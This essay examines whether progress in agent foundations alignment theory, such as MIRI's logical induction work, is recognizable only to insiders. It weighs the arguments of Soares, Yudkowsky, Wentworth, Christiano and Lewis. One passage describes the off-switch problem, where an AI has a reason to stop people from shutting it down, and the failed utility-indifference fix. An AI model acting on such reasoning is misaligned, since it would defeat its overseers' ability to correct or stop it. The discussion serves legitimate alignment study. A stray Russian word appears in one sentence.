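# Whether progress in foundational alignment theory is recognizable only by insiders

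## Foundational alignment theory and the problem of judging it

AI alignment is the technical problem of designing and training AI systems to do what their makers want, even when the systems become more capable than their makers. Researchers in agent foundations, a small branch of the field, study what reasoning, goals and decision-making are, for an ideal agent or for one that is part of the world it reasons about. They hope the answers will help align advanced AI. They use mathematics and philosophical argument and rarely build anything. Some of them think their real progress is conceptual and that people without years in the subject cannot recognize it. Critics answer that nobody could refute a claim of progress that outsiders cannot check. Meanwhile, funders, students and other scientists have had to form a view of the work.

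### What agent foundations researchers do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began this research and published its first agenda for it in 2014. For a few years people also called it "highly reliable agent design". *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) keeps that older name and lists topics including decision theory, realistic models of the world, reasoning under uncertainty about logic, and delegation from one agent to another. Researchers work on these topics because they are dissatisfied with the textbook model of an agent, which already knows everything that follows from its beliefs and interacts with the world only through clean input and output channels. A real AI system runs on a machine that is part of the world. It is far smaller than the world it has to model, and it may need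 to reason about itself. The researchers look for ways the standard models fail under those conditions and try to repair them.

Few people have ever worked on foundational alignment theory. In June 2024 the Agent Foundations team, which included the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI to work independently. MIRI (2024) explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly doubtful that such work would yield significant results in the time available. Independent researchers and small groups, such as Alex Altair's Dovetail, continue the work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists eight names under agent foundations. It estimates that three people work full-time on the neighbouring "learning-theoretic agenda", Vanessa Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and that over a hundred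 people test the capabilities of AI models.

Outsiders naturally ask what this work would let anyone build, which the researchers consider the wrong question. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote in a 2018 research update that solving these problems would not directly tell anyone how to build a well-aligned system. He said it would instead clear up confusions about ideas like "alignment", so that future developers could see the problem they face. He pointed to a parable of Yudkowsky's in which people try to land on the Moon before anyone has worked out calculus or Newtonian mechanics, and are held back by missing theory rather than a shortage of rocket parts.

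Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* (2025) describes the daily work as reading mathematics books, pacing while thinking hard, and trying to state and prove theorems. People often ask Altair what experiments the field plans to run, which feels to him like being asked for a soldered prototype. Powerful agents of the kind that worry him do not exist yet, and he thinks existing models do not show the phenomenon he wants to understand. He compares the field with the theory of computation, much of which people worked out by thinking once they had the right definition of a computer. Part of the field's work is to find out whether agency has such a definition. A follow-up post, *Agent Foundations Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025), observed that the discussion under Altair's essay did not settle what kind of subject agent foundations is.

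### Deconfusion and inferential distance

MIRI calls the goal of its research "deconfusion". Soares defined it as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", and used infinity as the example. As a ten-year-old, Soares wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. Later mathematicians, above all Georg Cantor, replaced the vague notion of infinity with exact ones. Two collections have the same size if their members pair off one to one. An endless list with eight members added still pairs off with the original list, so adding 8 doesn't change its size. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer, so the step that leads to 8 = 0 is not allowed. By twenty, Soares could think clearly about infinity without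 being as good a mathematician as Cantor, because other people had done the work and deconfusion can be passed from one person to another.

Soares asked what it means for an AI system to be "reasoning about the real world", a confusion that is still open. The Go program AlphaGo plainly reasons only about a board, whereas ancient hunter-gatherers were reasoning about the real world, although they had no idea that physical equations describe the universe. Soares had no good explanation for why a muddled picture of a forest full of spirits should count as a small model of reality when a chessboard does not, and took that as a sign that nobody could yet state the alignment problem precisely.

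Infinity is a favorable example of deconfusion because the confusion has been resolved, so any student who has taken a first course in set theory can compare the ideas before and after. Someone in 1700 who claimed to be halfway to clarity would have had much less to show, and agent foundations is now in roughly that position. Soares acknowledged that one had to discern the deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations, and he guessed that most people outside MIRI would still see no practical interest in the work. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, said that without the concept of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would have struck her as "mostly inane".

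The other idea that insiders use to explain the gap is inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the claim a speaker is making. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). Yudkowsky argues that people expect any true claim to be about one step away because humans evolved in small bands where everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but did not have to explain what an oasis is or why water is good to drink. In his example of how this expectation fails, a biologist defends evolution to a layman by saying that it is the simplest explanation. A physicist would find this persuasive, having grown up on the history of science from Newton to Einstein, but the layman finds it only mildly interesting. Because neither notices the missing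 steps, the layman thinks the biologist is arrogant for treating the remark as decisive, and the biologist thinks the layman is an idiot.

The essay's evolutionary story about ancestral bands is speculative and may or may not be right, but its observation about failed explanations does not depend on that story. More importantly here, an inferential distance is a finite number of steps, and Yudkowsky's remedy is to start from what the audience accepts and explain every step. The idea therefore explains why outsiders so often dismiss a specialist quickly, but it gives no reason to think that a patient outsider with a good guide would fail to understand.

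### A running example: logical induction

In 2016 MIRI released *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which contains probably the best-known theorem to come out of the agenda and addresses a gap in probability theory. Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π should presumably give about one chance in ten to the claim that it is a 7, but the laws of probability do not permit this. They require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The claim must then be as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument makes the denial certain and gives the claim a probability of 0. Standard theory therefore allows doubt about a coin toss, but not about anything a reasoner could in principle deduce, however long the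 deduction would take.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a replacement rule in terms of a market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence on a given day is the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow process produces proofs one at a time. The reasoner meets the "logical induction criterion" if, very roughly, no trader can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's prices while risking only a finite amount. The rule covers only traders whose strategies a computer can work out in polynomial time, which in practice means reasonably fast.

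Suppose the reasoner priced "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for ever larger n and never corrected the price. A trader could grow rich by repeatedly selling shares in amounts small enough to limit the risk, since only about one share in ten would pay out a dollar. So the prices must settle near 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits. Or suppose the reasoner priced "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 4" at 60 cents each, for program after program. A trader who sold both would collect $1.20 each time and owe at most a dollar. A reasoner that meets the criterion must therefore learn that a program can't output both, often long before it can run the programs.

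The main result is an algorithm that meets the criterion, with proofs that any reasoner meeting it has many other good properties. The reasoner's beliefs become consistent in the limit. It learns to trust its future beliefs over its present ones, and it can hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without falling into the usual paradoxes of self-reference. But the paper describes the account as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm is grossly inefficient, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

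A reader could follow all of this and still not know whether it matters. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution to the problem of logical uncertainty. They instead collect properties we intuitively expect of a good reasoner and show that their criterion guarantees many of them. Concluding from this that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is requires a further judgment that the paper's proofs don't supply.

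The link from this result to safe AI is less direct. In MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, Soares was "cautiously optimistic" that it would help with problems in alignment and sketched one way it might. An AI system that learns what people want by watching them might see someone blunder into a lost position at chess. If it models the player as a perfect reasoner, it may infer that the player wanted to lose. With a formal model of reasoners who have not yet worked out the consequences of their beliefs, it might infer a mistake instead. By 2018 Soares was calling logical inductors a clue to why people say "probably" in mathematics, and an interesting hint about how real AI systems might reason. These claims are modest, and an outsider could understand the theorem and still be unimpressed by them.

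### Four questions in one

When people argue about whether a result like this is progress, they are often answering different questions: whether it is correct, whether it was hard to get, whether it advances the agenda, and whether it helps make AI safe. The answers can differ, and each question can require different knowledge to answer.

The paper's correctness is the easy part to judge. Checking well over a hundred pages is tedious, but a competent logician can do it without any views on AI.

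Judging how difficult a result was to reach requires some knowledge of earlier attempts. Philosophers and statisticians had worried about logical uncertainty since at least 1950, and a proposal from 2013 turned out to have no computable approximation. MIRI reported that its researchers had one simple method for spotting patterns in what is provable and another for spotting statistical patterns, and were surprised to find the two incompatible. Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to do both at once. People who know this literature can appreciate the result, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the literature's "crown jewel". Someone could share this admiration for how it treats logical uncertainty and still think that the problem has no bearing on AI risk. A result can also be important without being very difficult. Salamon remarked that MIRI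 "got all excited" about logical induction even though it contained only a moderate amount of mathematics.

Whether the result advances the agenda depends on what the agenda is for, and insiders' statements about that vary. Rice and Manheim found four distinct arguments for the research. The most modest is that it has some incidental use for safety, in which case almost any clear result about reasoning counts as progress. Another is that it makes researchers less confused about agency, so a judge would have to decide whether they now think better than before. A more demanding argument requires a theory so exact that people could use it to build at least one advanced agent from the ground up and understand it. Logical induction could be at most a component of that theory, since it contains no method for making decisions. The most ambitious argument requires a theory that predicts what *any*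 agent will do, including one produced by an opaque training process. Rice and Manheim note that proponents have used more than one of these arguments, or have left it unclear which they meant. Two judges could agree about every line of the paper and still disagree about how much progress it represents, merely because they have different goals in mind.

Whether foundational research helps with safety also depends on what advanced AI will look like, how soon it will come, and whether some other approach will work, and no theorem settles these questions. In its 2024 announcement, MIRI praised the departing team for "stellar work" and also reported its leaders' pessimism about results arriving in time. These judgments are consistent, because one can think that the research was good, and even that it advanced the agenda, and still expect it to come too late to help.

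### Who is judging, and how strong the claim is

Researchers know the most about their own results and have the most at stake in them. The "insiders" in this dispute are these researchers and their peers in agent foundations, who have worked on the same problems for years and share the field's working intuitions. The field is so small that the two groups are nearly the same people, which limits how much independent support the peers can give. Soares wrote that MIRI used to require an extremely close fit on "research taste", a trained and largely unspoken sense of which problems and ideas are worth pursuing. Agreement among people hired for similar taste is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers.

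Further out are alignment researchers with other approaches. They share the worry about advanced AI, and many know the arguments, but they do not do this work. Then come academics in logic, philosophy, economics and computer science, who may know one of the component problems better than anyone at MIRI but not care about the purpose of solving it. An able researcher from either group who studies the work is an informed outsider. These have included the academics who reviewed several MIRI papers for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, but Rice and Manheim still wrote in 2022 that no academic discipline had fully evaluated the research. Funders are furthest from the mathematics but have to decide whether to support the work, usually by asking the other groups. From 2018 some of the work was unavailable to outsiders because MIRI had begun to keep new results private by default.

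The claim that only insiders can recognize progress has a weak and a strong form, and people conflate them. The weak claim is that outsiders need time and help. An able mathematician who reads a paper over a weekend will probably miss the point, but will probably understand it given several months and a patient guide. This is true of most specialised subjects, and inferential distance is enough to explain it. The strong claim is that outsiders cannot recognize progress at all without spending years doing the work themselves, however much is explained to them. Inferential distance cannot account for this, since explanation can cover a finite number of steps. The strong claim requires something that cannot be put into words, and research taste is the obvious candidate.

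The strong claim is more plausible for some of the four questions than for others. It is false about correctness, because anyone who can follow a proof can check it. It is hard to believe about difficulty, because people who know the neighbouring literature can judge that at least as well as MIRI can. It is most plausible about whether a result advances the agenda, since judging that may depend on a sense of which confusions are deep and which attempts to resolve them are dead ends. Judging whether the work will make AI safe depends in good part on forecasts about machine learning and the pace of AI development, and years spent proving theorems about ideal agents give insiders no obvious advantage over other alignment researchers in making those forecasts.

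## The view that only insiders can recognize progress

Few people have argued for the strong claim directly. The case for it comes mostly from remarks that Yudkowsky, Soares and John Wentworth, an independent agent foundations researcher, made while explaining their methods or complaining about the rest of the field. They gave several reasons to expect able outsiders to miss real progress, some of which apply much more broadly than others.

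### Good ideas look obvious afterwards

In a 2016 email describing MIRI's approach, Yudkowsky wrote that progress in AI safety "mainly looks like progress in conceptual clarity", and he used off switches as his example. Open Philanthropy saw parts of the email before its reviewers assessed MIRI's papers, and Soares (2016) later published those excerpts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*.

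An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a solution called utility indifference. Suppose the AI expects to score 10 points if it keeps running and 0 if someone switches it off. If it gets a bonus of 10 points whenever someone switches it off, it gains nothing by preventing that. Yudkowsky and his colleague Benya Fallenstein found that Armstrong's original version did not work at all. One way such an idea can fail is that an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses the switch has no reason to keep the switch working. Yudkowsky still counted the failed proposal as a lot of progress, because a student who has seen it knows that there is an open problem and won't "walk directly into the whirling razor blades".

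Yudkowsky expected the ideas that finally work to have "very simple cores" that take up three paragraphs. Any reviewer who had not spent five years struggling with the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought difficult proofs came from the places where MIRI was "flailing around" and grasping at complicated results to become slightly less confused. He compared the simple idea of a causal model, which is roughly a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, with the complicated things the computer scientist Judea Pearl went on to prove about it. If Yudkowsky is right, a reviewer who grades papers by difficulty will rank them in nearly the reverse order of their value.

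People underrate ideas that someone has just explained to them. Yudkowsky gave an example in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. For decades, most neural networks passed their signals through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that carries training signals back through many layers very poorly. A function called ReLU works far better, but it only replaces negative numbers with zero, so nobody would have admired it for its difficulty.

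Engineers did not have to struggle with sigmoids for five years to see that ReLU was an advance. They could train two networks and compare them. Epidemiologists and social scientists who had no part in developing Pearl's diagrams adopted them because they helped show when ordinary observations can settle a question about cause and effect. Outsiders can see the value of a simple idea if they have some way to test it. Insiders can fairly reply that nobody can yet run such a test on an idea about aligning superhuman AI. But that is a different argument from the claim that good ideas look obvious in hindsight, and insiders lack the test too. Many ideas also look obvious because they are, and researchers can struggle for five years and still arrive at one of them.

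Outsiders can correct for hindsight by looking at what capable people believed beforehand. Nate Soares recalled in a 2018 update that in 1998 serious people, including some of his colleagues, answered arguments about AI risk with replies like "we could just unplug it" or "the economy's already superintelligent". To judge whether an idea that can be explained in three paragraphs was obvious, outsiders can check old discussions to see how many people had it.

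Part of the email is also hard to reconcile with the strong claim. Yudkowsky thought most of the benefit came from posing problems so crisply that people could see they were open, and he pictured a battle for the hearts of future graduate students. Progress of that kind helps only if newcomers can recognize it.

### The question came before the theorem

Soares applied similar reasoning to logical induction. Before that result, MIRI had released two smaller papers on uncertainty about mathematics, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. Soares agreed with critics that both were technically unimpressive. The proof in the second had taken less than a week. But he was impressed by how Garrabrant, their main author, had arrived at the question, and he broke this down into four steps.

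Garrabrant began with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. AIXI is not itself computable, so its hypotheses do not include any world that contains AIXI. Garrabrant noticed that AIXI therefore fails at tasks that involve reasoning about itself, and that this failure is deep and hard to fix.

He then looked for the ability that AIXI lacks. One candidate was the ability to learn about mathematics while respecting which claims can prove or disprove others. For example, a reasoner with this ability takes into account that a program can't output both 3 and 4.

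The next step was to notice another candidate, learning from similar cases, as a reasoner does when it judges a distant digit of π by the digits it has already seen.

Finally, Garrabrant noticed that the obvious algorithm for each ability rules out the other, which was the surprise that led to logical induction.

The two early papers showed only that some algorithm, however impractical, could manage each ability separately. Soares thought the reviewers had mostly judged how hard it was to get from Garrabrant's insights to those demonstrations, which was the easy part. He didn't blame them, since it is much harder to judge in retrospect how difficult a half-formal insight was than how difficult it was to turn it into a theorem.

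Soares had other examples of what he called "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, implies that both programs find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice seems to have to wait for the other's. In 2016 Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, extended this to programs with limited resources for finding proofs. A game theorist can appreciate the result without having worked at MIRI, but she can't learn from the paper how hard it was to think of using Löb's theorem in game theory.

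Soares ran the organization that produced logical induction, and he gave his account of Garrabrant's path after the work had succeeded. Anyone can write a similar history for a paper that leads nowhere. Saying that someone "noticed" something also assumes that it is true. A sceptic could accept that Garrabrant's thoughts came in this order and still doubt that AIXI's trouble with self-reference reveals anything about the AI systems people will build.

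Outsiders can check some of the steps, however. AIXI's inability to represent itself is a mathematical fact, and so is the clash between the two obvious algorithms. A mathematician could confirm the clash by writing the algorithms down and trying each on the other's task. Only the judgment that these two abilities were the right ones to look for seems to depend on research taste.

The progress could also be put into words, since Soares explained the whole path in four sentences. Outsiders missed it because the papers left it out. Soares apologized for this in his 2018 update, admitting that his academic papers did a bad job of explaining what he had been confused about before. In a forecast written before the 2016 reviews, he guessed that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, or someone of similar caliber, would be at least a little excited to see the two early papers side by side. So he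 expected that a strong outsider who read those two papers would begin to see the point.

### Intuitions that nobody can yet put into words

Some of MIRI's reasons were harder to pass on. Soares described research as tugging on loose threads and said that choosing a thread is "very much a question of mathematical intuition". He found it very hard to explain the reasoning behind intuitions that were still "inchoate".

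MIRI's work on self-trust shows the kind of choice he meant. An agent that acts only on what it can prove, and wants to build a successor of the same sort, needs to trust the successor's proofs. But Löb's theorem implies that no consistent formal system of this kind can prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. One way around the obstacle is to stack the systems in levels, so that each can prove that the one below is reliable. An agent that starts at level one million can safely build a successor at level 999,999, and in practice the levels will never run out. When a reviewer suggested something along these lines, Soares answered that it helps "in a sense" but does not solve the underlying problem. MIRI had no plans to build agents like this. It thought the obstacle came from a gap in our theories of reasoning, and wanted to use the obstacle to find that gap.

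No proof can settle whether the obstacle is a symptom of something deeper or a quirk of formal logic. MIRI's researchers had a strong sense that it was a symptom but could not fully explain why. This is the best candidate so far for something only an insider can see.

In his 2018 update, Soares argued from history that such a sense can be right. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electrical and magnetic phenomena, guided by an intuition he could express only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, invented a formal language for it, and put the intuition into a few lines of equations. Archimedes did useful work in what we now call calculus some two thousand years before anyone turned it into a method students could learn. Soares thought MIRI's research was, at best, at the notebook stage. He called most of it "a form of rambling"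 and said that Faraday had no need to promote his journal, because he could wait for someone to distill it.

Soares added that he knew of no venue in AI where researchers at this stage could publish a result of the form "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y". Y tends to sound obviously true once stated, so it makes a poor conference paper. This complaint overlaps with Yudkowsky's point about hindsight.

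Faraday, however, had experiments that anyone could repeat. In 1821 he made a wire circle a magnet when a current ran through it, and he sent pocket-sized versions of the device to other scientists. In 1831 he showed that moving a magnet through a coil of wire makes a current flow. Outsiders recognized these discoveries quickly because they did not have to share his intuitions to do so. But many mathematically trained physicists found his picture of lines of force vague, and it took decades to win general acceptance. Agent foundations also has concepts that are hard to pin down, but it has no comparable experiments. It does have theorems, but a theorem shows what follows from a definition, and people mostly doubt whether the definitions fit real agents.

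Archimedes was in a similar position to Faraday. He found areas and volumes by imagining thin slices of a shape balanced on a lever. He did not regard this as proof, so he then proved the results by strict geometry, and readers could check these proofs without knowing about the lever.

Maxwell's part in the story is also evidence against the strong claim, because he was an informed outsider. He was forty years younger than Faraday, had trained in mathematics at Cambridge, and, according to Soares, got what he needed from reading. This took him years of hard work, but he didn't have to spend a career in Faraday's laboratory first.

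We also remember Faraday because he was right. Lord Kelvin had the intuition that atoms are knotted vortices in the ether, and gifted physicists worked on the theory for years. It led mathematicians to study knots, but it didn't explain what atoms are. Someone who encountered Kelvin's idea and Faraday's lines of force when each was new would have had trouble telling which to back from their supporters' enthusiasm.

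Soares could answer that MIRI did more than follow its enthusiasm. He wrote that its researchers had "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress", and these could in principle serve the purpose that repeatable experiments served for Faraday. He didn't explain in the update what the feats were, so readers can't use them to judge MIRI's progress. Soares also gave outsiders more credit than the strong claim allows. He thought that machine learning researchers began to take AI risk seriously only after the people warning about it had clarified their own ideas, and that respectable scientists had been correct to "smell nonsense" before then. People who can recognize that a set of concepts is incoherent should also be able to recognize when it becomes coherent.

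### What the field rewards

Yudkowsky went further in *AGI Ruin*, writing that the AI safety field mostly contains people who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that it has no "recognition function" for identifying real progress. He thought a billion dollars put into the field would produce mostly noise. He had little hope for hiring celebrated scientists, because they became famous in fields where results quickly show who is right, and they may do much worse without that feedback. They "cannot tell the difference between good and bad work", he wrote, and neither can funders unless he supervises them, which he lacks the stamina to do. He was a little more hopeful about paying people after the fact for work that turned out well. Reading the list in *AGI Ruin* would not make someone a core alignment researcher, he argued, because that required the ability to write such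 a list unprompted, which apparently nobody else had done.

This goes beyond the usual understanding of the strong claim. If most professional alignment researchers can't recognize progress either, then years in the subject are not enough, and the number of qualified judges falls to roughly one. Yudkowsky said that some of his analysis was sure to be mistaken, but he thought that finding the mistakes took the same rare ability as writing the list, which leaves nobody else able to check his judgment. His evidence that the ability is so rare is also thin. Other researchers may not have thought such a list was worth writing, and Yudkowsky himself allowed that some of them might have had the knowledge but lacked the skill to write it up.

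*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) offers an explanation for why the field lacks a way to recognize progress, and the explanation doesn't depend on rare talent. It starts from the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park and searches under a streetlight because the light is better there. In its example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant. Alice works on how to get an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors its overseers rely on. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into policy. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other and soon has small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob is producing something, though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes humanity safer.

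A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that 10 of 100 new researchers choose hard problems and 90 choose easy ones. After a year, 1 of the 10 and 72 of the 90 have results to show, and funders renew only those 73 grants. The share of funded researchers working on hard problems has dropped from 10% to under 1.5% in one round, without anyone acting in bad faith.

Wentworth thinks people also "flinch away" from hard problems before any funder is involved. They see no foothold in the first few seconds, turn to something easier, and find a justification afterwards. He thinks seeing footholds takes about the technical background of a physics postdoc, and he blames recruitment through university clubs for bringing in people who lack it.

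Paul Christiano, a prominent opponent of Yudkowsky, accepts part of this view. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agreed that researchers drift toward whatever is tractable and that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties. Christiano is an alignment researcher with a rival approach, and Soares called him "top-tier" in 2018. Since he and Yudkowsky disagree about so much but both think that tractability distorts the field, visible output is probably a poor measure of progress.

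Wentworth's model doesn't show that invisible progress is common, or that insiders can spot it. He says the model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones to study. He assumes they are not, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. In a later review of the post, one reader complained that most of it was a person who likes physics-style approaches objecting to the average researcher's taste. That is unkind, but the model does need someone to say whether Alice or Bob is working on the problem that matters. Outsiders also can't distinguish a researcher who has made a deep advance she can't explain from one who has made no advance.

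Funders who stop relying on visible results will most likely rely on the word of people they trust. Nobody can inspect those people's standards, so this can favor persuasive researchers, just as relying on visible results favors easy problems. Wentworth's post imagines the head of an AI company, "Sam", who consults two clever safety thinkers with very different views of the risk. One view implies that the company should stop racing to build advanced AI, and the other, "if you squint just right", doesn't. Sam adopts the convenient one. Wentworth presents this as a case of the field choosing what is easy, but it also shows what happens when the person choosing between theories can't check them. Sam could just as well have chosen based on charm or a shared vocabulary.

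*Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (Wentworth, 2023) mainly reports that money for alignment had become scarce, but in the comments Wentworth said he would rather the field had no money than government money. He was worried about what he called the "median researcher" problem, in which a field's ordinary members, not its best ones, determine which ideas spread. Bad studies flourished in psychology because the typical psychologist didn't know enough statistics to see through them, even if the best ones did. He thought cancer research also contains a lot of waste, but clinical trials eventually show which treatments work. Alignment has no equivalent, so he expected a flood of public money to fill the field with useless projects, and the people behind them would then set its standards.

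His psychology example supports distrusting a field's consensus, but not trusting private expertise. The people who exposed the bad studies reran the experiments and rechecked the statistics, and anyone with ordinary scientific training could follow their work. Researchers with years of experience in the affected areas had still believed the results.

Wentworth had a higher opinion of funders than Yudkowsky did. He thought that the people who had paid for alignment research so far mostly understood the problem well enough to pick out useful work. Another commenter, citing conversations with funders, replied that most decisions rested on superficial markers and that few grantmakers looked deeply into the technical details. Neither offered data. If Wentworth is right, some people who do not do the research can judge it well enough to be useful, and Yudkowsky's claim about funders is too strong.

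Christiano made the more general objection that in almost every field it is much easier to verify a good idea than to come up with one. He was discussing whether humans could check alignment research done by AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to research done by humans. If it holds, people who could never have found logical induction may still be able to judge it. Wentworth answered a version of this in the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, arguing that even one property we can't easily verify is enough to cause trouble if our survival depends on a system having it. Defenders of agent foundations can add that checking is easy in physics because physicists already have exact descriptions of what they study, and that their own research aims to find such descriptions for agents.

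Both sides can be right, because verifying an idea can be easier than discovering it and still be hard. If an idea takes ten years to find and one year to check, verification is ten times easier than discovery, but a reviewer who has only a weekend still can't do it. That would be good evidence for the weak claim, that verification is easier than discovery, and against the strong claim, that verification is easy.

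Yudkowsky also suggested that his own judgment could stand in for the missing recognition function. Christiano saw no sign that Yudkowsky had special expertise in how research progresses, and pointed out that he had bet against the existence of the Higgs boson. In the discussion under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one participant who had spent a lot of time on MIRI's writings said that deferring to them would have led to bad predictions. The participant meant the idea that an AI would improve itself to dominance within days or months, before anyone had built anything remotely comparable. Others replied that Yudkowsky's early writing had left the speed open, and that Christiano had made wrong forecasts too. Forecasting errors are only weak evidence here, because a person can be bad at forecasting AI and good at judging theories of agency. But forecasts are among the few cases where anyone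 can compare Yudkowsky's judgment with what happened, and they don't show that it is better than his critics' judgment.

### Illegible problems and illegible progress

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory and AI risk, draws a distinction that people could easily mistake for another argument on the insiders' side. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, so that they are unlikely to release an AI system while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot, so they may release the system without solving it. Dai concludes that work on legible problems can do harm, because solving them removes the obstacles that leaders can see and brings release forward while the illegible problems remain. Making an illegible problem legible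 would then be almost as good as solving it.

A follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025), lists examples. One is that human morality may largely come from people competing for status, with frightening results if AI amplifies it. Another is that the power AI gives people could corrupt their values. Dai wants many groups, including AI researchers and funders, to understand such problems.

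Some readers of the first post were unconvinced. One doubted that leaders would hold back even for problems they understood, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". The same reader suggested that more legible problems might also be more important, in which case Dai's advice would send scarce talent toward "fruitless navel-gazing".

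Dai's distinction concerns whether people can see that a problem needs solving, which is separate from whether they can recognize progress on it. Schoolchildren can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, but few mathematicians can follow the proof. Hardly any policymaker could say why logical uncertainty might matter for AI, but a logician can check the theorems about it. So even if agent foundations deals with important problems that most people overlook, that neglect is no evidence of whether the field's results are good or bad.

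Dai's program also depends on outsiders being able to learn. He counts an explanation of a problem as successful when people who had missed the problem come to see it. If they could see it only after years of research on it, explaining it to them would be pointless.

### Which claim the arguments support

Hindsight and Garrabrant's path to logical induction both provide good arguments for the weak claim. They explain why a reviewer who reads a finished paper and asks how hard the proof was could miss what mattered. But an outsider can look up what people used to believe, and an author can write down how the question arose, so neither argument shows that outsiders cannot judge progress.

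Selection effects are a reason to distrust publication counts and easy successes, but they don't show who judges progress better. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asserts the strong claim that only insiders can recognize progress, but he supports it mainly with his assessment of everyone else.

The argument from Faraday comes closest to supporting the strong claim. Someone can have a correct intuition before they are able to convey it, and MIRI's sense that the self-trust obstacle was a symptom of something deeper may have been one. In 2016, neither outsiders nor MIRI's researchers had a proof or experiment with which to judge it. The researchers had only their experience to go on. Experience sharpens judgment when people find out which of their guesses were wrong, and in this subject they rarely do. Soares hoped it would become easier to judge MIRI's intuitions objectively as MIRI built up a record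 of solving these problems or failing to solve them.

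## The charge that this makes the research unfalsifiable

If only insiders can recognize progress in a field, they will expect outsiders to see none, so no number of unimpressed outsiders will count as evidence against the field. In 2016 Gregory Lewis, a doctor who also wrote about effective charity, argued that MIRI had come close to defending itself this way. Open Philanthropy had recently published a mostly critical assessment of MIRI's papers. Lewis and Soares argued about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

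### Weak research or poor communication

Lewis saw two complaints in the assessment: that MIRI's research probably wouldn't help with AI risk, and that it wasn't very impressive as research. The второй complaint worried him more, because he thought AI risk was obscure enough to justify trying several directions, even if some turned out to be wrong. He knew that readers without the mathematical background couldn't assess MIRI's papers. But MIRI's response seemed to imply that even experts would miss the value of the work unless they had long conversations with MIRI, and he doubted that the inferential distance was that great.

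The experts had also had a good chance to understand the research. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, had spent over a hundred hours trying to do so. He and Christiano, who also took part, had both worked with MIRI before. Lewis struggled to imagine a fairer hearing. He argued that if people with that much time, background and goodwill remain unconvinced, the best explanation is that the research is misdirected or not very good. He thought that saying they hadn't understood it made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

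Lewis said that good papers, respect from other researchers in the field, or interest from industry would change his mind, and he thought logical induction might bring these if it took off. But he doubted that any further explanation from MIRI would persuade him. He had complained about its lack of tangible accomplishments more than four years earlier, and had since seen its work on decision theory attract a lot of publicity and then, in his view, sink into obscurity. He later lost a $1,000 bet that Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI's research would not improve.

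Soares wasn't surprised that most of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were unconvinced, because MIRI had hardly discussed the reasoning behind its agenda with them. Dewey's doubts did surprise him, and he took much of the blame. Dewey had asked questions like which specific failure an advanced AI would show if its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer them directly, when he should have said that MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems by working back from specific failures. When Dewey wrote up what he had learned partway through the process, Soares discovered that Dewey had repeatedly come away with a different concept from the one Soares thought he had explained. Soares wished he had asked Dewey much earlier to explain the ideas back to him.

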